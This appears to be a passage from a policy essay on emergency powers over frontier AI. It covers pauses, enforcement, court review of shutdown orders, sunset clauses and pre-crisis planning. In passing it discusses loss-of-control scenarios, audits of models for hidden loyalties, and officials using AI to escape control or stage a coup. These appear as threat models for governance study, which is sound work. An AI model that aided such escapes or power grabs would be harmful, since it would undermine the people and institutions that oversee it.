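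A pause's effect on the distribution of power depends on who has to stop. If the government continued its own research while companies paused, it would gain the advantage they lost, as it did with atomic energy in 1946. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence for any "person or entity", according to its summary, but how far the pause would bind the Pentagon matters more than how long it would last. A pause in the United States alone might also move the lead to another country. The bill would make international agreements and export controls part of American policy, but it could not make other governments agree.

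Enforcement raises the same problem. A pause works only if somebody can find hidden training runs, which requires information about chips, data centres and electricity use. The agency would have detailed knowledge of the whole industry even if it never ordered a shutdown. That knowledge would be much less dangerous if the agency could not build or use frontier models itself.

### Who should be able to end an emergency order

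The proposals offer several safeguards but disagree over when a court should decide. Requiring a ruling before the government can act prevents mistaken shutdowns but lets a real danger continue during the hearing. Ruling afterwards lets the government stop the danger sooner but allows mistaken shutdowns.

Suppose the government is right about the danger in 70% of cases. When it is right, each day of delay in shutting down carries a fixed chance of a $1 billion accident. When it is wrong, a shutdown costs the company and its customers $20 million a day. A judge takes five days to rule and is always right.

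| Arrangement | Expected cost if the daily danger is 1% | If the daily danger is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The government acts, and no judge hears the case for 45 days | $270 million | $270 million |
| A judge decides before the government can act | $34 million | $287 million |
| The government acts, and a judge must confirm the order within five days | $30 million | $30 million |

The first row resembles the FRONTIER Act with its full 45 days, and the second resembles Anthropic's draft. Waiting for a judge leads to much smaller losses when the danger is modest, and the two arrangements lead to about the same losses when it is severe. An immediate order that lapses unless a judge confirms it within days does better than the FRONTIER arrangement in both columns. None of the proposals includes such an order. The real advantage would be smaller because judges make mistakes, especially when assessing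 classified evidence about a new technology in a week. It would disappear if judges confirmed every order automatically.

Time limits need someone outside the executive to enforce them. The commerce secretary could renew a final order every 90 days for years by signing a new finding. Since the *Chadha* ruling, Congress cannot copy South Korea's legislative veto over martial law. It could instead make an order lapse after a second or third renewal unless both houses passed a law to keep it, much as the Brennan Center proposes for national emergencies.

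Judging by the counter-terrorism laws of 2001 and 2017, an expiry date on the whole statute might not end the powers but would give their critics some leverage. Definitions written in 2026, such as the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, will probably need revision within a few years anyway because frontier AI is changing so quickly. That bill lets officials only raise the threshold, which would take companies out of the law. The Kill Switch Act lets Homeland Security broaden or narrow its definitions.

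None of these checks would address the risk that the government keeps using a model it has barred others from using. A statute could forbid this, or allow it only for listed purposes, such as repairing software, and require a report to Congress on each use. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest safeguards for the models, including rules that stop them from helping with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and access for more than one institution. A legislature or court with its own access to a capable model could better question what officials said about it.

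### Planning before the crisis

Deciding in advance who will act, and with what authority, could reduce the need for improvised powers. Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments usually prepare for the threats they think most likely, an approach that fails when experts disagree widely about what AI will do. Britain's risk register ranked an influenza pandemic first from 2008 to 2020, and the plans built around influenza did not anticipate the spread of Covid-19 by people without symptoms.

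Their alternative starts with what a government must be able to do. They collected scenarios in four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over an AI system, and concentration of power. To avoid choosing only familiar threats, they varied the scenarios along three yes-or-no dimensions, including whether the harm was intended. They then rated government capabilities against each scenario on whether they applied, whether officials could use them in time, whether anything could replace them, how well they worked and how much they harmed others.

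Existing institutions could handle parts of the biological and cyber scenarios without special preparation, but they were much less ready for loss of control and concentration of power. In some loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities had no substitute, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. The results are very preliminary because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a large group of experts.

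In the study, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries helped in the widest range of scenarios without causing much harm. The power to contain a deployed model was decisive more often than any other capability, but still in only about a third of scenarios. If this pattern holds in a larger study, most preparation should go into staff, expertise and coordination, which increase the state's size more than its authority. Governments would also need shutdown powers, but in fewer cases than the attention to kill switches suggests.

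China's national emergency response plan, revised in 2025, now includes AI safety among the risks that officials must prepare for, alongside older ones such as cyberattacks. The plan puts the Communist Party in charge of emergency work, so it is much clearer than American law about who would act. But it offers little protection against leaders who keep the power afterwards, because no independent court or legislature could make them give it back.

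A government's plan for a biological attack can assume that the government is trying to stop the danger. In the concentration-of-power scenarios, the danger is a president, a minister or a security agency using AI to escape control, and a plan that gives those same people more authority would help them. Legislators, judges, state governments and AI companies would need their own plans, including how they would respond to an unlawful order and how they would warn the public.
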